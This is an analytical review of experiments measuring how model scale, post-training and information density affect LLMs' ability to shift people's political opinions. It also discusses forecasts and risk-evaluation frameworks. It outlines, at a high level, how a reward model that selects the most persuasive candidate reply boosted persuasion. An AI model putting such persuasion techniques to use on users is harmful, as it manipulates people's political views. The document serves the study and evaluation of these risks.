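The researchers ran three studies in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Because some people joined more than one study, there were 42,357 distinct participants. Each participant rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, then rated it again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight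 persuasion strategies.

Talking with a model was more persuasive than reading its text. A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more.

### Slopes for two groups of models

The models' effective compute varied by a factor of more than 60,000. Hackenburg and colleagues gave one group of open models, which they call chat-tuned, the same post-training on 100,000 general conversations not specific to persuasion. The other group, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, kept their developers' post-training.

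| Models | Gain in persuasive effect per tenfold increase in effective compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The chat-tuned models give the least confounded estimate of the effect of scale, because differences in post-training can't explain why the larger ones did better. The slope among the developers' models is indistinguishable from zero, but also barely distinguishable from the chat-tuned models' slope of 1.83. The two slopes differ by 1.39 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72.

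Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers post-train their models in different and undisclosed ways, which could hide an effect of scale. The compute figures for most of these models are also guesses. For GPT-4.5, the researchers multiplied an outside estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on remarks by industry insiders. Random errors in a measure of scale tend to make the effect of scale look smaller than it is.

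Another possibility is that all the developers' models already completed the task, so scale had little left to improve. We would expect that if scale affected persuasion only through task completion. We can't tell from the developers' models whether this is the reason, because their post-training varies along with their scale.

### Converting between compute and parameters

The 2.9 points from the single-message experiment are the gain per tenfold increase in parameters, while the 1.59 points are the gain per tenfold increase in compute. Compute also depends on the amount of training text, so comparing the two figures requires a conversion.

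At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model with ten times as many parameters would gain 1.6 points if it trained on the same amount of text and 3.2 points if it trained on ten times as much. The 2.9 figure lies between them.

The ten chat-tuned models in the first study allow a more direct comparison, since both their parameters and their compute are known. A simple line that gives each model equal weight rises by about 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, and by about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters. (The published slope of 1.83 comes from a weighted analysis that also includes two models from the second study.)

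In the same units, the slope of 2.8 for conversations is almost the same as the 2.9 from the single-message experiment, so there is no sign that scale matters less in conversation. The close match is probably partly luck, because the experiments used different countries, issues and tuning data.

### Models that can already do the task

If scale made models more persuasive only by helping them complete the task, persuasion should not rise with scale among models that always complete it. Hackenburg and colleagues have not reported this test. Their supplement lists task completion among the variables measured after the conversation in two of the three studies, but none of its 170 tables shows the effect of scale among only the models that complete the task, or the effect adjusted for completion. The conversation logs are private, so other researchers can't score the conversations themselves.

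The published effects of individual models allow a rough substitute. These are the chat-tuned models from the first study, in order of compute:

| Model | Effective compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | Persuasive effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.7 | 0.5 to 2.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.1 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.4 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
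| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.9 | 3.9 to 5.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 720 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.4 | 6.3 to 8.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.3 | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 6,300 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| Llama3-405B | 36,450 | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.3 |

Persuasion still rises with scale among larger models, but more slowly. From the smallest model up to Qwen1.5-7B, it rises by about 3.1 points per tenfold increase in compute. Among the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, it rises by about 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.6.

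The cutoff of 7 billion parameters is arbitrary. A stricter cutoff of 32 billion leaves only four models, and the slope across them, about 1.1 points, is far too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve to the chat-tuned models. It predicted their effects somewhat better than a straight line did, but the improvement was not significant, so they kept the line.

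A slope above 7 billion parameters counts against the completion-only explanation only if these models were already completing the task. Nobody has published their completion scores, but we can work out how often they would have had to fail for completion alone to explain the slope. If every successful conversation moved people by 8.7 points, the effect of the largest model, and failed conversations had no effect, Qwen1.5-14B would have had to fail in 44% of its conversations and Qwen1.5-72B in 28%. If failed conversations instead moved people 8.7 points in the wrong direction, the figures would be 22% and 14%.

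Those rates seem high for models of this size after tuning on 100,000 conversations, but they are possible, because a conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a short message does. It might, for example, start on the right side and then concede when the other person disagrees. Sampling error also makes the rates uncertain. If Qwen1.5-72B's true effect were at the top of its interval, its failure rate would be about 15% even if its failures were harmless.

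The most plausible explanation is that very small models become much more persuasive as they learn to hold a coherent conversation, and larger ones improve more slowly because of something the task completion score doesn't measure.

### Different post-training at the same scale

Two versions of GPT-4o provide better evidence that competent models can differ in persuasiveness. In the third study, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The gap was 3.15 points without the conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training.

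Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale. Based on their overall slope for persuasion against compute, a model would need roughly 100 to 160 times as much compute to match the newer version's gain. They conclude that future gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training than from scale.

The comparison is a little unfair to scale because it sets the largest difference found between two versions of a model against an average slope. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4o, so the claim that only post-training changed is an inference. But the result makes it hard to believe that persuasion stops improving once a model completes the task. Both versions were capable models, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, already had a perfect score in the single-message experiment.

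Qwen1.5-72B allows a cleaner comparison, because its size is public and the first study tested two versions of it. The version with the researchers' general chat-tuning had an effect of 6.3 points. The chat version post-trained by its developer had an effect of 8.7 points, as large as that of Llama3-405B. Scale can't explain the 2.4-point difference, since both versions have the same number of parameters and the same effective compute.

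#### Training for persuasion

In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect. A reward model worked much better. They trained this model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

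| Model | Effect without the reward model (points) | Effect with it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |

With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, GPT-4o, a much larger model, chose each of the small Llama's replies, so post-training alone did not make up for the lack of scale.

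The reward model also shrank the gap between the two Llamas from 1.7 points to 0.8, which is close to the margin of error. One reason could be that picking the best of 12 replies removes those that are confused or on the wrong side, and the smaller model probably writes more of them. If so, using the reward model was roughly an experimental version of statistically adjusting for task completion, and it removed much of the larger model's advantage. But the reward model also picked the best arguments among the usable replies, so the result can't separate better task completion from better arguing.

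### Counting the claims

If something besides task completion makes models persuasive, the leading candidate is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these claims with GPT-4o, whose counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76 in the preprint and 0.77 in the later version. The preprint's interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect. The estimate compares eight persuasion strategies within each set of conversations, which is a small number for estimating a correlation.

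The researchers also asked how much the number of claims could explain why opinion change varied between experimental conditions. They predicted how many claims a model would make under each combination of model, strategy, post-training and personalization, then used that number to predict people's opinions. They compared this with a second prediction of opinion change made directly from the conditions. Information density, meaning the number of claims, accounted for 44% of the variation that the conditions produced, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

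Based on this evidence, Hackenburg and colleagues call information density a "key mechanism" behind the gains in persuasion. That is a stronger term than the "potential mediator" of the single-message article, three of whose authors, including both lead authors, also worked on the conversation experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues treat making more claims as part of how a model persuades, so they don't subtract its effect as they would a confounder's when measuring how persuasive the model is. If larger models make more claims, then by the same reasoning the resulting persuasion would be an effect of scale.

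### What random prompts can establish

The argument for calling information density a mechanism relies on random assignment. The researchers chose each model's strategy at random and put it in the prompt, and some strategies led to many more claims than others. This rules out one alternative explanation, that curious or open-minded participants might draw more facts out of a model and also be easier to persuade.

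Random assignment isolates the effect of each prompt. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect by 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Attributing that gain to the number of claims requires assuming that the prompt affects opinions only by changing that number. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and it is the usual weak point when researchers use one randomized variable to study the effect of another.

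The assumption is implausible here because prompting a model for facts may also change its tone, length, apparent confidence and choice of arguments. It did change accuracy in some models. In fact-checking, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

The results for individual prompts in the third study also conflict with the assumption:

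| Strategy in the prompt | Claims per conversation | Mean agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Debating techniques | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Free choice among all strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Saying that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| No particular strategy | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Listening first, then arguing | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| Appealing to the person's moral values | 2.1 | 69.9 |

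Models that said other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as models with no particular strategy. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but they were 0.9 points less persuasive. Perhaps claims about what most people think are easy to check but not very convincing. If so, persuasion depends on the content of the claims as well as their number.

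Extra claims also explain little of the reward model's effect. With it, the chat-tuned models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points of their 2.32-point gain. The reward model must have worked mostly in other ways, unless the claims it favored were much more effective than average.

Information may still persuade people. The prompt that produced the most claims was also the most persuasive overall, and participants' reports of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern. But the evidence supports a looser conclusion than the word "mechanism" suggests. Instructions and training that make models more informative usually make them more persuasive, and the number of claims is one sign of this.

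The evidence on scale is also incomplete, because the researchers randomized the prompts but not the models' compute, and the supplement has no table of the scale slope after adjusting for the number of claims. If larger models make more claims, this adjustment would probably shrink the slope. It would also have the same problem as adjusting for task completion, because the number of claims would be a result of scale.

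### Newer models against expert persuaders

The newest large experiments with human participants compare models with people rather than with smaller models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The models were still 4.6 points more persuasive.

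The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. They were then about as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against the AI (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

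The limits are better evidence about information than the prompts because they directly restricted how much a model could write. They still aren't a clean test of the number of claims, since shorter messages leave less room for explanation and slower ones give people more time to think of objections. Participants rated the limited models much lower on the strength of their arguments and how much people learned from them, but also somewhat lower on feeling understood and enjoyment.

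Hackenburg and colleagues then added the logarithm of the number of claims to a regression comparing AI and human persuaders, an adjustment much like the one in the single-message experiment. The difference was no longer significant. It was 0.9 points when the sample excluded the limited models, and 1.4 points in the opposite direction when it included them.

Here too, the models' advantage over the debaters disappears after an adjustment for a feature of the text. The adjustment gives little reason to doubt that the models were more persuasive, because participants were randomly assigned to a model or a debater, and those who met a model changed their minds more. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the adjusted result as explaining why the models were more persuasive. The same reasoning applies to the adjusted comparison between large and small models, although the evidence there is weaker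 because model size wasn't randomly assigned.

These experiments do not separate the effects of scale and post-training. All the AI persuaders were commercial models post-trained by their developers, and the article does not analyze results by size or compute. The models' average effect in the first two studies was 13.9 points, more than most models achieved in the earlier conversation experiments. That could be due to greater scale, better post-training, or differences between the experiments. For example, every model in the attitude studies used the facts-and-evidence prompt, which was one of eight strategies in the earlier experiments.

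The limits on length and speed show that a model's persuasiveness can change by about 4 points while its size and post-training stay the same. The gap in persuasiveness between larger and smaller models could therefore depend a lot on how much each is allowed to write. If larger models tend to write longer and more informative replies, a fixed word limit would hide part of their advantage, much as an adjustment for length would.

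We also don't know whether the advantage of larger models lasts. In the earlier experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, but the researchers estimated this only for GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether larger models kept their lead over smaller ones. In the newer experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An advantage of one or two points from greater scale would be very hard to detect after that decline.

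### Models persuading other models

Some researchers study persuasion without human participants by having one model try to change another's answer. This is much cheaper and makes it easy to pair models of different sizes. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* found a size advantage that disappeared in mixed pairs. It used tasks such as deciding whether a sentence was sarcastic, in which the judge saw the other model's answer and a short explanation.

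How far a judge moved depended more on the judge than on the model trying to persuade it. Average susceptibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for average persuasiveness. Gemma-27B was the most easily influenced judge even though it almost always gave the same answer when working alone.

These results matter for systems in which AI agents check each other's work. They are weak evidence about political persuasion, because a model that relabels a sentence after reading another model's answer may be doing something quite different from a person who changes their mind about immigration.

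## What each reading predicts for larger models

In their single-message article, Hackenburg and colleagues forecast that a new model built with existing techniques may not be significantly more persuasive than current ones, "even if it is orders of magnitude larger". One basis for this is the flattening curve that relates persuasion to model size. The other is a ceiling argument:

1. Larger models were more persuasive because they completed the task more reliably.
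2. The frontier models already score 3 out of 3, so a larger model can't score higher.
3. Making models larger will therefore add little to their persuasiveness.

The 2024 preprint is close to this version. In the article, Hackenburg and colleagues make the first step conditional and limit the forecast to short political messages, such as emails and social media posts. They also assume that nobody has trained the model to persuade or given it information about the reader.

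### What the ceiling argument assumes

The conclusion follows only if larger models have no other way to become more persuasive, a score of 3 leaves no room for improvement, and the model is still limited to one message of about 200 words.

According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, language understanding, coherence and reasoning tend to improve with model size and can make arguments more convincing. The task completion score covers coherence and a basic understanding of the instructions, but not reasoning. With 24 models, a remaining slope of 0.6 could easily have missed significance, so the adjusted slope can't rule out a contribution from reasoning. A slope of 0.6 would add about 1.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, even if the task completion score stayed the same.

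Some abilities, however, improve with size without making a model more persuasive. In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger chat-tuned models made more accurate claims. But when they compared models with expert humans, they found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Larger models could therefore become more accurate without becoming more persuasive.

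A perfect score doesn't prove that a model always completes the task. Each frontier model wrote only 30 messages, and a model that fails one time in 20 has a 21% chance of writing 30 in a row without failing. A perfect record is reasonably compatible with failure rates of up to about 10%. Still, better task completion could make single messages only slightly more persuasive. If failed messages have no effect, eliminating a 5% failure rate would raise an effect of 9 points by only about half a point.

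Models may be able to become more persuasive even after they reach the maximum task completion score. In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a machine learning model to find the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and post-training. They estimated that a conversation under these conditions moves people by 15.9 points, compared with 10.6 points for a typical frontier model. Existing models can therefore persuade considerably better than they usually do, so reliable task completion isn't the limit of their persuasiveness. This doesn't show that additional scale would produce the same improvement.

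Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication according to which people can be persuaded only so far. If 200 words can't move most readers by more than a certain amount, the curve will flatten however well models argue, and better post-training won't help much either. We can't tell from a flat curve alone whether the score, the models or the readers have reached a maximum.

The third assumption, that the setting stays the same, is the easiest to violate. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text can't bring out. One might be the ability to supply a lot of relevant information. In the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the logarithm of the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 conditions. Limiting the models to human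 length and speed cut their claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and their persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the lost claims explain the whole drop, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points.

Unlike a score capped at 3, the number of claims has no maximum, but each additional claim helps less. A model that already makes 37 claims would have to make 37 more to gain another 2.6 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may be unable to absorb that many. In a 200-word message, a model would run out of words long before it made that many claims.

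### Why opposite readings agree about the frontier

The confounder and mediator readings disagree about whether size ever mattered, but they make the same forecast for frontier models writing short messages.

On the confounder reading, larger models were more persuasive because of another factor, such as better training text, so adding parameters alone won't make a model more persuasive. On the mediator reading, adding parameters helped because it made models write clearly and follow instructions. The frontier models already do both, so more parameters won't help them either.

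Whether the adjustment was overcontrol therefore makes almost no difference to this forecast. Finding that larger frontier models are no more persuasive also wouldn't show which reading is right, because someone could correctly predict that plateau while being wrong about why small models were less persuasive.

Only the proxy reading allows for continued gains, because an unmeasured skill in argument could keep improving after the score reached 3. But it doesn't guarantee them, since that skill could also level off, or readers could stop responding to improvements in it.

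### Where failures are still common

The readings diverge when models often fail at the task. The following table compares models that differ in size but have equally good training text and suitable tuning:

| Setting | Confounder | Mediator | Proxy for skill in argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models writing short English messages | No gain from scale | Almost no gain | Gain if the skill is still improving |
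| Very small models | No gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Languages in which models write poorly | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Long conversations in which models lose track | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Campaigns with many steps | No gain | Gain | Gain |

#### Small and cheap models

The disagreement about small models matters for who can produce persuasive text. If the confounder reading is right, someone with a tiny model could make it as persuasive as a much larger one by improving its training text or tuning. If the mediator reading is right, the model also needs enough parameters to complete the task reliably.

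The size a model needed to write clear messages may have been fairly small in the single-message experiment, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-7B were about as persuasive as the frontier models. Developers might train later models to write equally clear messages with fewer parameters, so the benefit of size could disappear at a smaller size than it did in 2024. The mediator reading would still be correct, because size would still help models below the new threshold.

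#### Weaker languages

The frontier models got their perfect scores in English. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, so the experiment provides no evidence about languages with much less training text. Models probably make more mistakes in those languages, and on the mediator reading, a larger model would be more persuasive because it would make fewer of them.

The confounder reading implies that more or better training text in a language would make a model more persuasive in that language, but that more parameters would not. Developers may change both at once, in which case a gain in persuasiveness in Welsh, for example, from one model to the next would provide little evidence about the effect of size.

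#### Conversations and campaigns

Longer tasks create more opportunities to fail. If a model completes each step with the same probability, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result, its chance of completing the whole task is that probability multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Reliability at each step | One step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
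| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% barely matters for a single message, but it raises the chance of success in a 50-step campaign from 61% to 95%. If greater size improves reliability, the mediator reading predicts large returns to scale in campaigns even after returns have disappeared for single messages.

This calculation overstates the harm mistakes do in real campaigns, because a model or a person can notice a mistake and correct it. A chatbot that briefly argues for the wrong side may also recover in its next reply. But the calculation still shows why a model can get the top score on a task and have plenty of room to improve on a longer version of it.

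Measurements of AI agents suggest that models still have room to improve at completing long tasks. Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cites a finding by the evaluation organization METR that, as of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people almost five hours about half the time. METR's May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts the task length for the same success rate at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. These aren't persuasion tasks, and developers changed more than scale between the two models, so the comparison shows only that success on short tasks doesn't imply reliability on long ones.

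Larger chat-tuned models were more persuasive in the conversation experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the reading that fluency and task completion are only confounders, but it fits both the mediator and proxy readings if smaller models fail at the task more often.

The effect of scale could depend on the outcome measured as well as the task. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and effects on attitudes and behavior could be uncorrelated. If larger models persuade mainly by supplying more information, they might keep changing more opinions without getting more people to sign petitions.

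### Extrapolating beyond 300 billion parameters

Hackenburg and colleagues fitted five curves to the relationship between model size and persuasion. The log-linear curve and the power law have no upper limit, while the other three eventually level off.

The table shows how well each curve fits and what it implies for models larger than 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) resembles the Akaike criterion (AIC) but penalizes complicated curves more heavily. On both criteria, a score further from the best curve's score means a worse fit. The prediction error is measured on models left out of the fit.

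| Curve | AIC above the best | BIC above the best | Prediction error | Gain at 3 trillion parameters | Gain at 30 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | Under 1 point | 1.25 points |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 | Not given | Not given |
| Log-linear | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 | Not given | Perhaps 5 points |
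| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 | Not given | Not given |

The log-linear gains follow from the main slope of 1.26, with 95% intervals of 1.5 to 4.3 points at 3 trillion parameters and 3.0 to 8.6 points at 30 trillion. Hackenburg and colleagues say the power law implies gains of perhaps as much as 5 points. They don't name a model size, but presumably mean 30 trillion parameters, the larger of the two sizes they considered.

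The curves fit the existing data almost equally well, but their forecasts differ by several points. Only saturating growth fits clearly worse. The log-logistic curve has a better AIC than the log-linear one, but their BICs differ by only 1.5, with the log-linear curve ahead of the logistic one. The prediction errors of the best four curves differ by only 0.12 points. Predicting the result for a model in the middle of the range from those around it is also a much easier test of a curve than predicting the result for a model a hundred times larger than any in the sample.

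#### How the calculation treats readers and models

The AIC differences probably overstate the evidence for flattening. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted these curves to individual readers' opinions, without the terms for variation between messages, models and issues that they used in the main analysis. The size of the BIC penalty implies that the calculation counted about 19,500 readers as separate observations. But people who read messages from the same model aren't independent evidence about the effect of size, because that model's peculiarities affect all of them.

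This matters most for the largest models, which had about 2,440 readers each. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, averaging over that many readers leaves a variance of about 0.26. Variation between messages adds about 0.39 and variation between models adds 0.96, so the variance of a large model's average around the curve is about six times what the calculation assumes. These models largely determine whether the curve flattens at the upper end.

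The main analysis accounts for differences between models, and it shows no clear evidence of flattening beyond the log-linear curve. When Hackenburg and colleagues added quadratic and cubic terms, which would let the line bend, neither term significantly improved the prediction. This doesn't prove that the line stays straight, since 24 models may be too few to detect a bend.

The developers of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have not disclosed the models' sizes. If each has 1.7 trillion parameters, they achieved the same persuasion with far more parameters, and the curve looks flatter. Under that assumption, Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the log-logistic and logistic curves, with AIC advantages of roughly 15 to 25 over the alternatives. But this result depends heavily on those two models, which their developers also tuned differently from the rest.

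#### What a later model adds

Single messages in the conversation experiments allow a rough check of the log-linear curve. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 6.1 points for a 200-word message from GPT-4o and 6.9 points for one from GPT-4.5, a model with an estimated 5.5 times as much effective compute. If OpenAI used the extra compute to increase parameters and training text by the same factor, GPT-4.5 would have about 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-4o, and the curve would predict a gain of about 1.1 points.

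The observed difference of 0.8 is close to that prediction, but it is too small to rule out a flatter curve. The two results also come from different studies with different sets of issues, and GPT-4.5 probably differs from GPT-4o in post-training as well as size.

#### Using the forecasts

The log-logistic curve predicts a gain of 1.25 points at 30 trillion parameters. Someone who gives that curve a probability of 80% and the log-linear curve 20% would have an average forecast of about 2.2 points, because the log-linear curve predicts a much larger gain. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the difference between 1 and 5 points can decide elections, although a change in survey answers immediately after reading a message isn't the same as a change in votes.

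These are also averages over issues. On the log-linear curve, slopes vary enough between issues that a tenfold increase in parameters could plausibly change the effect on a new issue by about −1 to 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the preprint that some of this variation may be proportional to the size of the messages' effects on each issue. A model that gains 1 point on an issue where messages have large effects may gain only half a point where the effects are half as large.

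These curves relate model size directly to persuasion, without including task completion, so the overcontrol objection doesn't apply to them. Even if the adjustment were a complete mistake, the log-logistic forecast would still be 1.25 points.

How much we should trust an extrapolation depends on why the curve flattens. If persuasion levels off because models have stopped failing at the task, there is a reason to expect the plateau to continue in the same setting. If it only appears to level off because of how two companies tuned their models, the curve is unchanged, but we no longer have that reason to extrapolate from it.

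### Forecasting the next release

A forecast for scale alone predicts what happens when a model gets larger and nothing else changes. But a company's next model will probably also have different post-training, and it may have different training text or a different architecture.

For conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues forecast a gain of 1.59 points for a model with ten times the compute of the current frontier and 3.19 points for one with a hundred times as much. These are increases of 15% and 30% over their baseline of 10.6 points. The researchers question how long companies can keep increasing compute at the necessary rate.

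Their results for existing models show how badly such a forecast can do when other things change. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 probably used much more compute than GPT-4o, so we can compare their expected gains with the actual differences from two versions of GPT-4o:

| Model | Estimated compute relative to GPT-4o | Gain expected from scale alone | Difference from GPT-4o of August 2024 | Difference from GPT-4o of March 2025 |
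|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 times | 1.2 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| Grok-3 | 12 times | 1.7 | 0.4 | −2.7 |

Both larger models were more persuasive than the older GPT-4o, as the scaling line predicts, but less persuasive than the newer one. The forecast for Grok-3 was wrong by more than 4 points. The slope could accurately describe the effect of scale and still give a poor forecast for the next release.

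Persuasiveness also varies by developer in newer models. Chen found that Claude models were the most persuasive of the frontier models tested and Grok the least. Prompts that emphasized information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT substantially less so. This difference complicates forecasts based on information density.

Gains from post-training may shrink for frontier models too. The reward model that added 2.32 points to the chat-tuned models added only 0.63 on average to models that developers had already post-trained. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' models may write more consistent replies, leaving the reward model less variation to choose from. The 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o therefore may not recur with every new release.

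A new release could be less persuasive than its predecessor if its developer trains it to refuse political requests. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this a more likely safeguard than training it to argue badly.

### How risk evaluations use the scaling result

Hackenburg and colleagues noted in their paper on the single-message experiment that leading AI companies had begun to develop safety frameworks that covered evaluating and forecasting persuasiveness. These frameworks have to deal with the models that companies release. A flat curve of persuasiveness against parameter count alone is therefore a weak reason to skip a persuasion test on a new model.

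*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares models by capability, a broader measure than size. It summarizes experiments by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to shift people's opinions on nine controversial topics. More capable models were more successful, especially advanced reasoning models. Weaker models often made people firmer in their original opinions.

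General capability may predict how persuasive a new model will be better than parameter count does, because it also reflects post-training and training for reasoning. For the same reason, the correlation between capability and persuasion can't show how much more persuasive a model would become if a developer increased only its size. The backfire effect makes the relationship harder to extrapolate, because some of the improvement among weaker models may come from no longer moving people away from the position being argued, and a frontier model that rarely does this can't gain much more by doing it less.

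*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that the main levers of persuasion were factually rich responses, not personalization or model scaling. This is reasonable as a comparison of what someone can change today, because asking a model for more facts is much easier than building a larger one. But richer answers may be one way that scale increases persuasion, so treating the finding as a causal claim about scale risks the same mistake as the strongest interpretation of the task completion result.

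*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also points out that existing experiments don't measure how often models use manipulative cues. The scaling forecasts have the same gap, because they predict how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade people. Even a correct forecast of no further gain wouldn't show whether larger models will use manipulative tactics more or less often.

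## Experiments that could tell the readings apart

Hackenburg and colleagues have published the 720 model-written messages and the survey data, so researchers can begin testing the three readings without recruiting participants. Further tests would need new participants, because only an experiment can vary how well a message completes the task without changing its argument.

### Reanalyzing the published messages

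The simplest reanalysis is to keep only the messages that score 3 out of 3 for task completion and estimate how persuasiveness changes with model size among them. Each model wrote one message per issue from each of three prompts, so researchers can compare messages that models in the same family wrote on the same issue from the same prompt. If the larger models still persuade better, task completion can't fully explain their advantage.

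A positive slope would be more informative than a flat one. The messages a small model completes may be unusually good for that model, which would make the slope too small. If larger models were still more persuasive, they would be so despite this bias. A flat slope could mean either that size adds nothing to a completed message or that selection has hidden the gain.

Researchers could avoid selecting among drafts by keeping only the models whose 30 messages all score 3. But few models would be left, and a small model that qualified would probably have had unusually good training text. If the ten models with at least 9 billion parameters all qualified, and effects varied between messages, models and issues as much as in the main analysis, the slope would have a standard error of roughly 0.46. The true slope would then have to be about 1.3, as steep as the original slope across all 24 models,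 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the usual target in planning a study.

Comparing readers of the failed messages with the control group would also give an experimental estimate of those messages' effect, because readers were assigned at random. If 100 messages argued for the wrong side and each had 12 readers, the data would have an 80% chance of detecting an average backfire of about 2.4 points. A backfire that large would suggest that much of the steep rise in persuasiveness near the top of the score comes from arguing for the correct side. Researchers would first have to check GPT-4's verdicts on which side each message took, since that was its least accurate item.

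### Setting task completion by experiment

A reanalysis can only compare messages that happened to succeed with messages that happened to fail, and these may differ in many other ways. The comparison can therefore mix up two effects of a feature. In *Text-Transport* (2023), the natural effect of a feature includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. For example, optimistic texts also tend to express positive emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the isolated effect as what the feature does when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it.

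On the proxy reading, task completion has a large natural effect on persuasion because good arguments accompany it, but its isolated effect is small. Researchers have to change task completion themselves to measure the isolated effect.

One method is to correct a small model's messages. An editor fixes the spelling, grammar and broken sentences but adds no reasons, and each reader sees either the original or the corrected version. Editing can make a message legible, but a message that argues for the wrong side needs a new argument, and gibberish has no argument to keep. The method therefore suits models in the middle of the range, whose messages make a recognizable case but are badly written.

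Degrading a large model's messages avoids that problem because they already contain the argument. Researchers could add errors at the rate found in a small model's text, or replace some sentences with material about another issue. To imitate messages that argue for the wrong side, they could ask the large model to argue for the opposite position. The main risk is that the added errors won't resemble real ones. Random typos are annoying but easy to ignore, whereas a small model's mistakes may make it hard to tell what the message is claiming.

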